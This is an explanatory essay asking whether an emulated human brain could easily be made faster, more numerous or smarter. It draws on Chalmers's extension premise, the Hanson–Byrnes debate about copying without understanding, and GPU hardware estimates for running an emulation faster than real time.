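# Whether an Emulated Mind Could Be Smoothly Enhanced in Speed and Scale

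## What an emulated mind is and how the argument for easy enhancement runs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular human brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which still supplies the field's definitions, defines the goal as a model faithful enough to behave much as the original brain would. An emulated mind is a running emulation of a whole human brain, and none exists today. The economist Robin Hanson calls one an "em", and other writers call it an "upload".

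Much of the interest in emulating a mind comes from what might follow the first success. A program runs faster on a faster machine, and a second copy costs little beyond the hardware. Many people conclude that an emulated mind could soon become superhuman, through upgrades that anyone able to copy a brain would already know how to make. This conclusion covers several upgrades that have quite different requirements.

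### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where it means reproducing the low-level workings of one machine or program inside another. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, apply it to brains as follows. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal processes, at a chosen level of detail. (Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely, for running any model of neurons on a computer.)

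Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the actual memory trace or report that there is none. The two differ because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

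Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally, which helps later in distinguishing one upgrade from another. A system has state x(t) at time t, input I and output O. The state changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

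Brains probably fail the strict test, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard: the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy may then diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original might also have developed.

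An emulation reproduces a system only down to "a chosen level of detail". Someone who emulates an old computer, for example, reproduces its stored bits and how the processor handles them, but ignores the electrons in its circuits. Brain emulation assumes that brains also have a level below which the details don't matter, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the project is infeasible without one. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, participants put that level somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations in each part of a cell. Nobody has settled the question since.

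### What a copy requires

A copy needs a scan of the brain's wiring, a functional model, and a computer that can run the two together.

The scan has to record which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. A 2026 memo by djbinder, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. The synapse count is much less certain than the neuron count. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the most precise count they cite, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Assuming about 100 bits per synapse, djbinder estimates that the wiring would take roughly 2 petabytes to store. The neurons' own settings add less than one per cent. The raw images would take up about a million times more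 space. Current imaging methods also destroy the brain, because technicians must preserve it chemically and then slice it or swell it with a gel before any microscope can resolve the synapses.

Besides a wiring diagram, an emulation needs a functional model, which supplies the rules by which the emulated neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. These rules get harder to establish as the timescale lengthens. The biophysics of how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds is well understood. Synapses also strengthen or weaken briefly, over seconds at most. Researchers know least about plasticity, the lasting change in synapses and wiring through which a brain learns and remembers. Lasting changes in synaptic strength occur over minutes to hours, and whole connections grow or disappear over days to weeks. To learn the rule for a synapse, researchers would ideally examine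 it closely, let the animal live for a day, and examine it again, but the methods with enough resolution kill the tissue. Laboratory preparations allow repeated measurement, but under conditions that may not resemble a working brain.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) expects that a human-scale model would probably need all the computing power of a large data centre.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires a complete enough record of its parts and the local rules by which they interact, but not a theory of why the whole thinks. Suppose that rhythmic firing across the brain binds separate features into one concept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of individual neurons, a correct model of those neurons will produce it, even if the programmers have never heard of it. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is necessary in practice, if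 only to know which data to collect and how to test the result. Still, being able to proceed without a theory of intelligence is what makes emulation look attractive compared with other ways of building a mind, and the argument for easy enhancement relies heavily on it.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The worm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, the most advanced model of the whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces its zigzag crawl. According to djbinder's memo, the model's synapses are fixed, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any particular worm. Progress is limited more by a lack of data than by computing power. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once, for minutes at a time, and without recordings modellers have to guess how strongly each connection acts.

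Emulation of the fruit fly brain is further along. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues covered more than 127,000 neurons of the adult brain and treated each as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Such a unit adds up incoming signals, the total leaks away over time, and if the total reaches a threshold, the unit fires and resets. The modellers took connection strengths from the number of synapses in the wiring map and tuned a single parameter for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, right.

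In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body. Andregg (2026) announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and gave the fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91 per cent, the same figure the 2024 model had scored without a body. The company's technical account two days later, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. Every 15 milliseconds, touch and taste in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, the brain model computes a response, and a handful of neurons that carry commands to the body control turning, forward speed, grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The visual system runs but has little effect on behaviour so far. Eon Systems lists plasticity, learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing.

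The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that within weeks Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had wired a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. If a few hundred worm neurons can drive fly legs after enough training, a walking virtual fly is weak evidence that its brain model works like a fly's. Shiu, head of engineering at Eon, told the magazine that Eon's system was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The evidence for feeding and grooming is better because the 2024 team checked those predictions against real animals.

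Maps are progressing faster than models. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, describes the wiring of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. The nerve cord matters for emulation because Eon's fly had no model of one and used trained controllers instead. But the map is a scan, and it can't run without a functional model.

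The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all of it. The largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons. Models of the mouse brain also cover only regions, and one of the most detailed represents a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 neurons.

The gap between scale and fidelity is enormous for humans. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and the original release included only 104 fully checked neurons. Yet in 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, at 1/120 of the speed of a living brain. They extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. Schons notes that the scan was a million times too coarse to show single cells, and that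 the model averaged about 600 synapses per neuron, which is a fifth to a tenth of the real number, or less. The model was a useful test of what supercomputers can handle, but it was not a copy of that researcher's brain.

Most of these models, like the worm model, have fixed synapses and so cannot learn. The Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million rat neurons is a partial exception because it included brief changes in synaptic strength. Januszewski and Jain describe another, a 2026 study that used a wiring map to help explain how one circuit in the elephantnose fish's hindbrain learns. Neither produced an emulated brain that acquires memories. Without plasticity, djbinder estimates, an emulated person might stay coherent for seconds or minutes of conversation, and could not remember the beginning of a working day at the end of it. Discussions of enhancing emulated minds therefore assume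 an emulation well beyond any of these, one that can learn over months and years as a person does.

### The argument for easy enhancement

Proponents seldom spell the argument out. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the conclusion as obvious even while opposing the research: an emulation could raise its own intelligence by modifying itself. Written out in steps, the common version runs:

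1. Engineers can copy a human brain in software, closely enough that the copy keeps the original's abilities.
2. Engineers can run software faster, make more copies of it, and enlarge it.
3. So engineers can make a copied mind superhuman by the same means.

The first premise depends on future science, but one can grant it to see what follows. The second is close to common knowledge for speed and copying, but "enlarge" is ambiguous. It can mean giving a program more memory, which only requires buying hardware, or giving it a new ability, which requires a programmer who understands the code well enough to add to it. No programmer wrote an emulation's wiring. It came from a scan, and the method was appealing because the builders did not have to understand what they copied. The philosopher David Chalmers objects at this point that a method for copying brains need not be a method for improving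 them.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "superhuman" can mean several things. A thousand competent accountants can do what no single human can, and so can one accountant who works a thousand times faster, but neither case involves anyone better at accounting.

### What "enhance" can mean

Enhancement here means any change that makes an emulated mind faster, more numerous or more intelligent. The proposals involve four things an engineer might alter and one hoped-for result.

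Speed is the simplest kind of enhancement. An emulation runs in real time when one second of emulated brain activity takes one second on the clock. Subjective time, the time the emulated mind experiences, equals clock time multiplied by speed, so at 5 times real time the mind has five hours to think in each hour on the clock. Running faster doesn't change the rule f in Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, and the same states follow one another in the same order, only sooner. Making more copies doesn't change f either. Two copies start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ, but neither is smarter than the original.

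Shortening conduction delays, the time signals take to travel between neurons, is different from increasing an emulation's speed, though both sound like "thinking faster". An engineer could shorten these delays while the neurons themselves kept their usual pace. This would change f, because a neuron's response depends on which signals reach it together, and the new delays would alter which ones do. Adding neurons or synapses changes f and also enlarges the state x, and someone or some process has to determine what the new parts connect to.

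The hoped-for result is quality of thought, which means solving harder problems or making fewer mistakes in the same amount of subjective time. This is what people usually mean by a more intelligent mind. An engineer can set the speed to 5 and the number of copies to 100, but no software setting controls quality of thought, so the engineer has to change something else and hope that thinking improves. djbinder doubts that it would improve easily. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, lost sleep badly impairs memory storage, and a variant that changes a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. These small changes already shift how a person thinks or feels, and making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention, with effects that would be hard to predict. This argument from analogy leaves room for changes that happen to help, but it puts the burden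 of proof on anyone who expects intelligence to be as easy to raise as clock speed.

### What "smooth" can mean

A smooth path from copying a mind to enhancing it would have three properties. It would require no understanding beyond what copying took, each change would add a small gain, and progress over time would have no long halts or sudden jumps. In practice, a path can have some of these properties without the others.

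A bakery owner, for example, might inherit a bread recipe without knowing why it works. She buys a second oven, bakes the same loaves in it, and doubles her output overnight, which is a large step that takes no new understanding. Then a restaurant asks for bigger loaves. She can add a few grams of dough at a time, but each addition leaves the middle a little rawer, and before long she has to learn something about heat. She can also fill the spare shelves in her ovens one tin at a time, which takes no new understanding and brings small gains until the shelves are full. After that, nothing improves until an electrician rewires the building for a third oven six months later.

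The last two properties are the easiest to confuse. One concerns how much each change adds, and the other concerns when the changes arrive. A hundred tiny improvements made in the same week would still look sudden. Copying an emulated mind, like buying the second oven, takes no new insight and doubles the number of minds in one step. If each mind fills a large data centre, however, the third may have to wait until somebody builds another.

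## Whether a method for copying brains is also a method for improving them

Chalmers (2010) objects to the idea that enhancement would be easy in *The Singularity*, a paper otherwise sympathetic to rapid progress. The paper examines the "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Chalmers divides the argument into premises so that critics have to say which one they reject. Brain emulation strongly supports his claim that human-level machines are possible, but gives much less support to his claim that better ones will soon follow.

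### The extension premise

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. An emulated mind of ordinary ability would count as AI. Emulation is also his main reason for expecting AI. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave as intelligently as the original.

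He calls the move from AI to AI+ the extension premise, and defends it in four steps:

1. If people create AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So if people create AI, they will soon create AI+, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them.

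"Soon" here means within decades. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, so steps 2 and 3 are more or less true by definition. The argument therefore depends on step 1, which is appealing because new computing products have historically made old ones obsolete quickly.

Chalmers also stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. An emulated accountant of average ability who runs a thousand times faster than the original is therefore AI, but not AI+. Without this stipulation, faster hardware alone could satisfy the extension premise.

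The line between a faster mind and a better one can look artificial at the extremes. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He put it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in the algorithm, then simply choosing which to call "intelligence". The separation is fairly clean for an emulated mind, because running it faster does not change the rule f.

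### Why a better copy is only a more exact copy

Chalmers thinks most ways of making AI look extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program they have written, and if AI came from machine learning or artificial evolution, they could refine the procedure and run it for longer. But the standard way to make a human-level intelligence today is to have a baby, and that method is not extendible, though it has worked for a very long time. As Chalmers points out, people do not produce genius babies by getting better at sex. Genetic engineering might someday change this, but the improvement would come from knowing which genes to alter, which parents have never needed to know to have a baby.

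He describes brain emulation as "not obviously extendible" for a similar reason. Emulating a brain better makes the result more intelligent only up to a point, and the early gains could easily mislead people watching the technology develop. An early emulation of a chess player might forget the position every few minutes. It might play a decent game once the engineers correct its model of memory, and a better one once they correct the timing of its neurons. Each improvement in the method would produce a more capable system, as the definition of an extendible method requires, but the engineers would only be removing errors. The emulation's rating would rise steeply and then level off at the original player's once the remaining errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, which is the standard Sandberg and Bostrom suggest.

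The engineers could get a more capable emulation by scanning a more capable person, such as a better chess player. This needs no theory of intelligence, but it can only reach the top of the human range, and AI+ begins just above that.

Chalmers qualifies his point heavily. He thinks emulations might help people reach AI+ much sooner, because emulated researchers on faster hardware, or in large clusters, could look for another method. People might also raise the intelligence of emulated brains by modifying them significantly, and researchers might learn enough about cognition from brain simulations to build something better. He concludes only that emulation "will not on its own suffice" and that some other path has to supplement it. He keeps the extension premise because he expects a non-extendible method such as emulation to lead fairly soon to an extendible one.

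His argument shows only that being able to copy a mind doesn't imply being able to make it smarter. It leaves open how hard that further step would be. A photocopier can't correct the spelling in a letter, but a person may be able to do so easily, or may not be able to read the language. To find out which case an emulated brain resembles, we would have to know something about brains and about what the people copying them would have learned.

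The missing step could also be quite small. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, and Chalmers replied that "small finite extendibility is enough". The extension premise only has to cover the step from AI to AI+. If engineers began with an emulation of one of the most intelligent people alive, a genuine improvement of a few per cent could be enough. Later steps fall under the amplification premise, which assumes that more intelligent designers keep finding new methods.

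### The possibility of a local maximum

Even an improvement of a few per cent might be out of reach. Chalmers considers an opponent who says that human intelligence is at a local maximum, meaning that no small change to a human brain would make it more intelligent, though a very different mind might be more intelligent. If so, engineers could not improve an emulated brain through a series of small gains, however well they understood its parts.

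Chalmers finds this unlikely because the landscape has an enormous number of dimensions, and a mind is at a local maximum only if no direction leads up. In his reply he adds that the space of possible computations is vast, and that evolution, working without a plan, is very unlikely to have got near its limits. He also says that designers need not climb in small steps. They can see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

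The point about dimensions is good evidence that an upward path exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. An engineer could adjust more than a hundred trillion synapses and has no obvious way to tell which edits would help. Trying random edits and keeping the best is one option, but it has its own difficulties. Hill-leaping is even less useful to someone who can only copy brains, because picking out a promising but distant design requires some idea of what makes minds intelligent. Emulation was attractive because it seemed possible without that understanding.

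Evolution's record can support either side. Natural selection has had a long time to find simple improvements to the brain, which suggests that few remain. But it was limited to animals whose heads could fit through a birth canal and whose brains could run on the food they found. An emulation has neither constraint, so a design that was the best available for an animal might be easy to improve in software. Nobody knows how much of the limit on human intelligence comes from such constraints and how much from the way the brain is organised.

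### How much understanding a copy requires

If copying a brain required a deep understanding of it, the builders of the first emulation would already have much of what they needed to improve it. People who write about emulation disagree sharply on whether copying requires that understanding.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares emulating a brain to porting software, which means moving a program to a different kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it if she understands the language it was written in. In the brain, the equivalent of that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others, but they would not need to understand the brain's larger organisation. Hanson expects such models to exist because ordinary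 physics and chemistry act locally and because brain states survive small disturbances, though he allows that the models may be hard to find. He also thinks that people with such limited understanding would not modify their copies much.

Critics find this hard to believe. Nobody, they reply, could replicate a working car while knowing nothing about how it works.

The car analogy is fair, and it partly supports both sides. Mechanics with a perfect scanner and a machine that can make any part could copy a car bolt by bolt without a theory of combustion. They would still have to know that the fluid in the tank matters and the dust on the dashboard doesn't, and they would need some idea of what a healthy engine sounds like to tell a good copy from a bad one. But they could know all this without knowing how to build a faster car.

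Sandberg and Bostrom draw the same distinction for brains. Detail knowledge covers how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, while functional understanding explains why it is organised that way. They consider the two logically separate, so they expect emulation to need little theory. How much understanding a team needs also depends on the level at which it models the brain. A model built from whole brain regions has few pieces, but the modellers must know what each region computes. A model built from molecules needs mostly basic physics, along with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Up to a point, then, a team can use hardware to make up for what it doesn't understand, but the more it does so, the less it will learn from the finished emulation about what to change.

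The stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about thirty neurons in lobsters and crabs, shows that biologists can model a neural circuit in detail without fully understanding how it works. They know how its neurons connect, and Sandberg and Bostrom list it among the few neural systems whose models are not far simpler than the real thing. Yet Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes a history of neuroscience according to which decades of recording and modelling have still not fully revealed how the circuit's limited functions emerge.

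Byrnes, who tries to work out the brain's algorithms, also describes a case where scientists understood the function long before they could model the parts. When a mother's young suckle, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. That function is easy to describe, but building a model of the individual cells that reproduced the pulses took decades, even though the cells were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what the model had to reproduce. The cells turned out to release oxytocin from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, which a model based on textbook neurons would have left out.

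Byrnes uses such cases to argue that copying without understanding will probably fail. The porting comparison depends on the brain having a fairly small set of component types, arranged into many different circuits. Byrnes suspects that the brain has roughly as many odd component types as circuits to understand. If so, ignoring the circuits saves little work. He prefers to map a brain's connections, work out what its circuits do, and then build software around that knowledge.

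A copy made without understanding how the brain works would be a giant list of neurons, each with a long identifying number, a set of properties and connections to other neurons on the list. A copy made through understanding would look more like ordinary research code, with readable learning algorithms, variables with names such as "value function", and databases filled with one person's memories and habits. According to Byrnes, random changes to the opaque list would mostly just break it, but people could start experimenting with the readable version at once. They might give the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace the innate human drives with a drive to maximise a company's share price. Byrnes considers these experiments extraordinarily dangerous, and wishes the opaque copy were feasible because it would be much harder to tamper with.

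The argument for easy enhancement combines Hanson's view that people can copy a brain without understanding it with the easy modification that Byrnes expects only from people who do understand it. If Hanson is right, the first emulated minds may come sooner and be hard to improve. They may be much easier to improve if Byrnes is right, but only because their builders would already have done the difficult work of understanding the brain.

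Byrnes imagines training a new mind with a larger cortex, with more neurons, which is not quite the same as upgrading an existing person. Knowing how brains learn would help engineers grow a more intelligent mind from the beginning, but someone who has already been copied has a lifetime of learning stored in the old wiring, and getting that mind to use extra neurons is a separate problem.

### Brains and legacy software

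Hanson (2016) returned to the difficulty of modifying brains in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange about his book *The Age of Em*. He asks the reader to imagine dozens of financial programs written decades ago, all doing similar work. The code is tangled, and only the object code survives, which contains the instructions for the processor but not the names and comments that programmers write for one another. The programs still run well, but it would be very hard to extract from them a clean, general financial system that does the same work. Hanson thinks extracting a generic mind from scanned human brains would be hard for the same reason.

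Rafal Smigrodzki, the list member he was answering, thought the analogy failed in several ways. Programmers wrote old financial software line by line, whereas brains organise themselves. A few principles, acting on generic tissue and local input, produce the enormous detail of an adult's memories, and an engineer who knew those principles could ignore most of the detail. He also argued that brains are modular, and that by the time anyone can emulate one, scientists will have built whole fields describing it at many levels. As an example, he pointed to brain-machine interfaces, in which a few hundred electrodes and some software move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord.

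Hanson replied that learning does not remove the difficulty, which remains if the financial programs are replaced with old statistical ones that also learn from data. He said nobody knows that brains are more modular than ordinary software, or that their principles work without masses of implementation detail. He thought the limb experiments were only one piece of evidence, and that calling the brain a different and therefore much more tractable type of software sounded like "wishful thinking".

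Smigrodzki's best point is about self-organisation, and Byrnes offers some independent support for it. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the brain's design and build the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that the brain has at most hundreds or a few thousand functional components to understand. The design is therefore far smaller than a list of every synapse, and the comparison with hand-written code overstates how much there is to learn. But there is still a lot to learn, and a short set of instructions can be very hard to reconstruct from its results.

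The limb experiments are weaker evidence than Smigrodzki suggests. They show that engineers can replace part of the pathway between an intention to move and a movement. Planning a proof or noticing a flaw in a contract may not depend on any comparable pathway that they could replace.

In the meantime, engineers could treat an emulated mind the way companies often treat an old program they are afraid to change, by leaving its core alone and building new tools around it. Hanson noted in 1994 that the brain evolved in much the same way, mostly keeping old systems and adding new modules around them. Better notes, faster calculators and search tools could make an emulated mind more productive without changing its wiring, although people with biological brains can use many of the same tools.

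### Learning rules as a test

Plasticity is the least understood part of any functional model and the hardest test for both sides. Sandberg and Bostrom include learning in their standards for success. In their scheme, an emulation might show sleep-like and waking activity but lack the full learning capacity of its species, which the next level requires. The level above that is the emulation of an individual, which keeps most of that individual's memories and skills.

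A plasticity rule describes how individual parts of the brain change. For example, when one neuron fires just before another, the synapse between them might strengthen by a certain amount, and a chemical signal might double the effect. A modeller could get every such rule right without knowing how the changes add up to learning French. Hanson's comparison with porting software therefore still holds in principle, because these rules are part of the language that someone doing the porting has to know.

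Slow processes inside neurons make their behaviour much harder to understand. If a rat eats something new and feels sick several hours later, it learns to avoid that taste. Sickness within seconds or minutes, or after several days, does not have this effect. Byrnes describes a likely mechanism, which the neuroscientists Adaikkan and Rosenblum found in 2015. A new taste sets off two molecular processes in the relevant neurons 15 to 30 minutes later. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that assumed a neuron's behaviour depends only on the previous few seconds could collect excellent data from these cells and be unable to make sense of it. Many receptors in the brain also start chains of chemical signals inside the cell, which can alter almost anything about the cell, including its plasticity rules, over almost any period.

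Byrnes also concludes that builders don't know whether they have measured the right things until their model reproduces the right behaviour, and that without a theory of what a part is for, they have no idea how to repair it. He is right that they would need to compare the whole emulation with a real animal or person, but that comparison takes very little theory. A tester can see that an emulated rat keeps eating the food that made it sick without knowing why rats evolved to avoid such food. Theory would make repairs far quicker, and that speed might determine whether the project ever succeeds, but the finished copy needs only the correct rules.

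If the builders do find these rules, they would have a set of adjustable numbers that no brain surgeon has ever had, including one that controls how much a synapse changes after each experience. Increasing that number might help the emulated mind learn faster, or it might cause trivial new memories to overwrite old ones. An engineer who knows the rule would know which number to change and how the change affects a single synapse. To predict the effect on the whole mind, the engineer would have to understand how the whole mind works or make the change and observe the result.

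### What a running copy lets researchers do

A running emulation would make experimentation much easier. Chalmers argues that brute-force emulation could come without much theory, and that the theory "could come later once one can experiment easily with the emulation". He is replying to a critic who holds that designing a superhuman mind requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expect a finished emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience. Schons sees emulations as tools for discovering the computational solutions found in nature, and expects researchers to run at least some experiments digitally before trying them in living subjects.

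A team could test whether a small change to one plasticity rule would improve an emulated mathematician's work by saving her complete state, running two copies and making the change in only one. Both copies would get the same problems in the same order, with the same random numbers driving any noise in the model. They would start equally rested, and neither would have seen the problems before. No experiment on biological people can match this, because a person can meet a problem for the first time only once. The researchers could also record every variable at every time step without disturbing the model. If the change made the altered copy confused or miserable, they could stop the run and restore the saved state.

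Researchers could also examine the same synapse day after day, which the destructive methods of present-day neuroscience rule out. But they could not discover the original learning rules this way, because the emulation follows the rules its builders gave it. Watching those rules operate shows what they do in combination but not whether real synapses obey them. The emulation contains only what its builders included, so if they replaced the chemistry of a synapse with one simple equation, no experiment on the emulation can reveal how that chemistry might be improved.

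An unaltered copy given identical inputs will repeat itself exactly, but brains are probably chaotic, so even a trivial edit could set off a different train of thought. If the altered copy then solves a problem that the other copy missed, the edit may have helped, or she may have been lucky. The team would have to repeat the comparison from many saved states and average the results. Each run uses computing time, and changes to learning may take months of subjective time to show their effects. Even at 5 times real time, simulating a year of the mathematician's life takes more than ten weeks.

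The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulated microprocessor, a chip whose design is completely understood by engineers. They could observe everything in it and disable its transistors one at a time. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago, the methods did not produce the level of understanding a typical electrical engineering student would have. Jonas and Kording did not try every method, and chips differ from brains in many ways. But they fell short despite having plenty of data, and data is mainly what a running emulation would provide. Kording concluded that progress requires better theories and methods of analysis as well as better experiments.

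In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes expects that people trying to build an emulation would necessarily learn enough about the brain's learning algorithms to write their own versions. Before the first emulation was ready to run, somebody would presumably use those algorithms to build a brain-like AI that copies no particular person.

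## Running the same mind faster

An engineer can run an emulated mind faster without knowing anything about how it thinks, because the rule f stays the same. The rule doesn't specify how long each step takes, so speed doesn't change the result, just as a long division has the same answer however fast it is written out. If an emulated mathematician gets stuck on a proof when run in real time, she will get stuck at the same point when run 100 times faster, but less time will have passed on the clock.

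This only works if everything speeds up by the same factor. A signal that takes 5 milliseconds of brain time to cross the emulated brain must still take 5 milliseconds of brain time. Inputs must also arrive at the same moments of brain time, so the mathematician's virtual office has to run 100 times faster too.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers emulations that run much faster than humans, in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed is about four and a half years. But these examples describe what such a mind could do if it existed, and the hardware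 to run it is a separate problem.

### The hardware for one mind

djbinder's 2026 memo includes a rough estimate of that hardware, prepared with help from the AI model Claude. It starts from the more detailed of two brain models whose costs Zanichelli and colleagues worked out. Each neuron in this model has five sections, and the computer tracks the electrical currents through the membrane of each one. The synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. The simulation advances in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps.

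Running the emulation in real time takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per second if the computer updates every synapse at every step. Synapses account for 98 per cent of these operations. djbinder measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). An H100 can do about 67 trillion of these operations per second without its fastest circuits, which are unsuitable because they multiply dense blocks of numbers and the brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. The arithmetic alone would therefore take about 200,000 H100s.

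Moving the data is harder still. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes, so reading 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second requires moving 27 billion billion bytes per second out of memory. One H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second, so this would take about nine million H100s. djbinder expects that reusing data already on the chip would reduce the number to somewhat under a million.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, between one and five times a second on average, so in more than 99.9 per cent of steps no spike reaches a given synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's variables decay exponentially, so the computer can find their current values with one formula instead of thousands of small steps. Each update then takes about 100 operations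 instead of 8, but at one spike per second the synapse needs one update per second instead of 10,000. The total falls from 80,000 operations per second to 100.

That is an 800-fold saving on synapses, but djbinder expects the whole simulation to gain only 10- to 50-fold. The voltages inside neurons change continuously, so the computer still has to update them at every step. A spike's targets are also scattered across memory, and GPUs read scattered data inefficiently. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the savings can shrink in large, dense networks with high firing rates, where keeping track of the events adds its own overhead.

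Once the simulation is event-driven, memory capacity becomes the main constraint, because the computer has to store idle synapses as well as busy ones. djbinder estimates that the synapses, including the extra variables they need for learning, would fill about 3.5 petabytes. Storing them would take roughly 40,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. djbinder reaches a central estimate of 20,000 and an optimistic one of 10,000 by assuming that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harm. Nobody has shown this for a model of this kind.

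Some extra speed requires almost no additional hardware, because the emulation needs more GPUs for memory than for arithmetic. In the central case, running the mind in real time would take about 5,000 H100s for arithmetic but 20,000 for memory. Those 20,000 can do about four times the arithmetic that real time needs, and the operator can use the surplus to run the mind faster.

Hanson used the same difference between computing and memory to estimate how slowly emulated minds might run. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that a mind running twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. Slowing a mind down therefore saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Using the prices of the time, Hanson put that point at around a ten-billionth of human speed. In djbinder's estimate, it is above human speed, at least partly because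 a mind running at a useful pace must keep its synapses in fast, expensive memory beside the processors. If that estimate is right, the first emulated minds might run at a few times real time because running them more slowly would save little.

### The time available for each step

Further gains are more difficult because each state depends on the one before, so the processors can share the work within a step but cannot start the next one early. They must finish each 0.1-millisecond step in 20 microseconds to run at 5 times real time, 10 microseconds at 10 times and 1 microsecond at 100 times. At Bostrom's million times real time, they have a tenth of a nanosecond, in which light travels about 3 centimetres.

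In djbinder's central case, each of the 20,000 H100s holds 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron requires about 345 operations per step. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds per step with lower-precision numbers, which roughly double the processor's speed. By the memo's figures, handling the spikes adds about 2 more. At 5 times real time, this leaves about 7 microseconds for communication between processors. At 10 times, updating the neurons alone takes too long. djbinder concludes that emulated minds could run at up to about 5 times real time, and that 10 times is unlikely.

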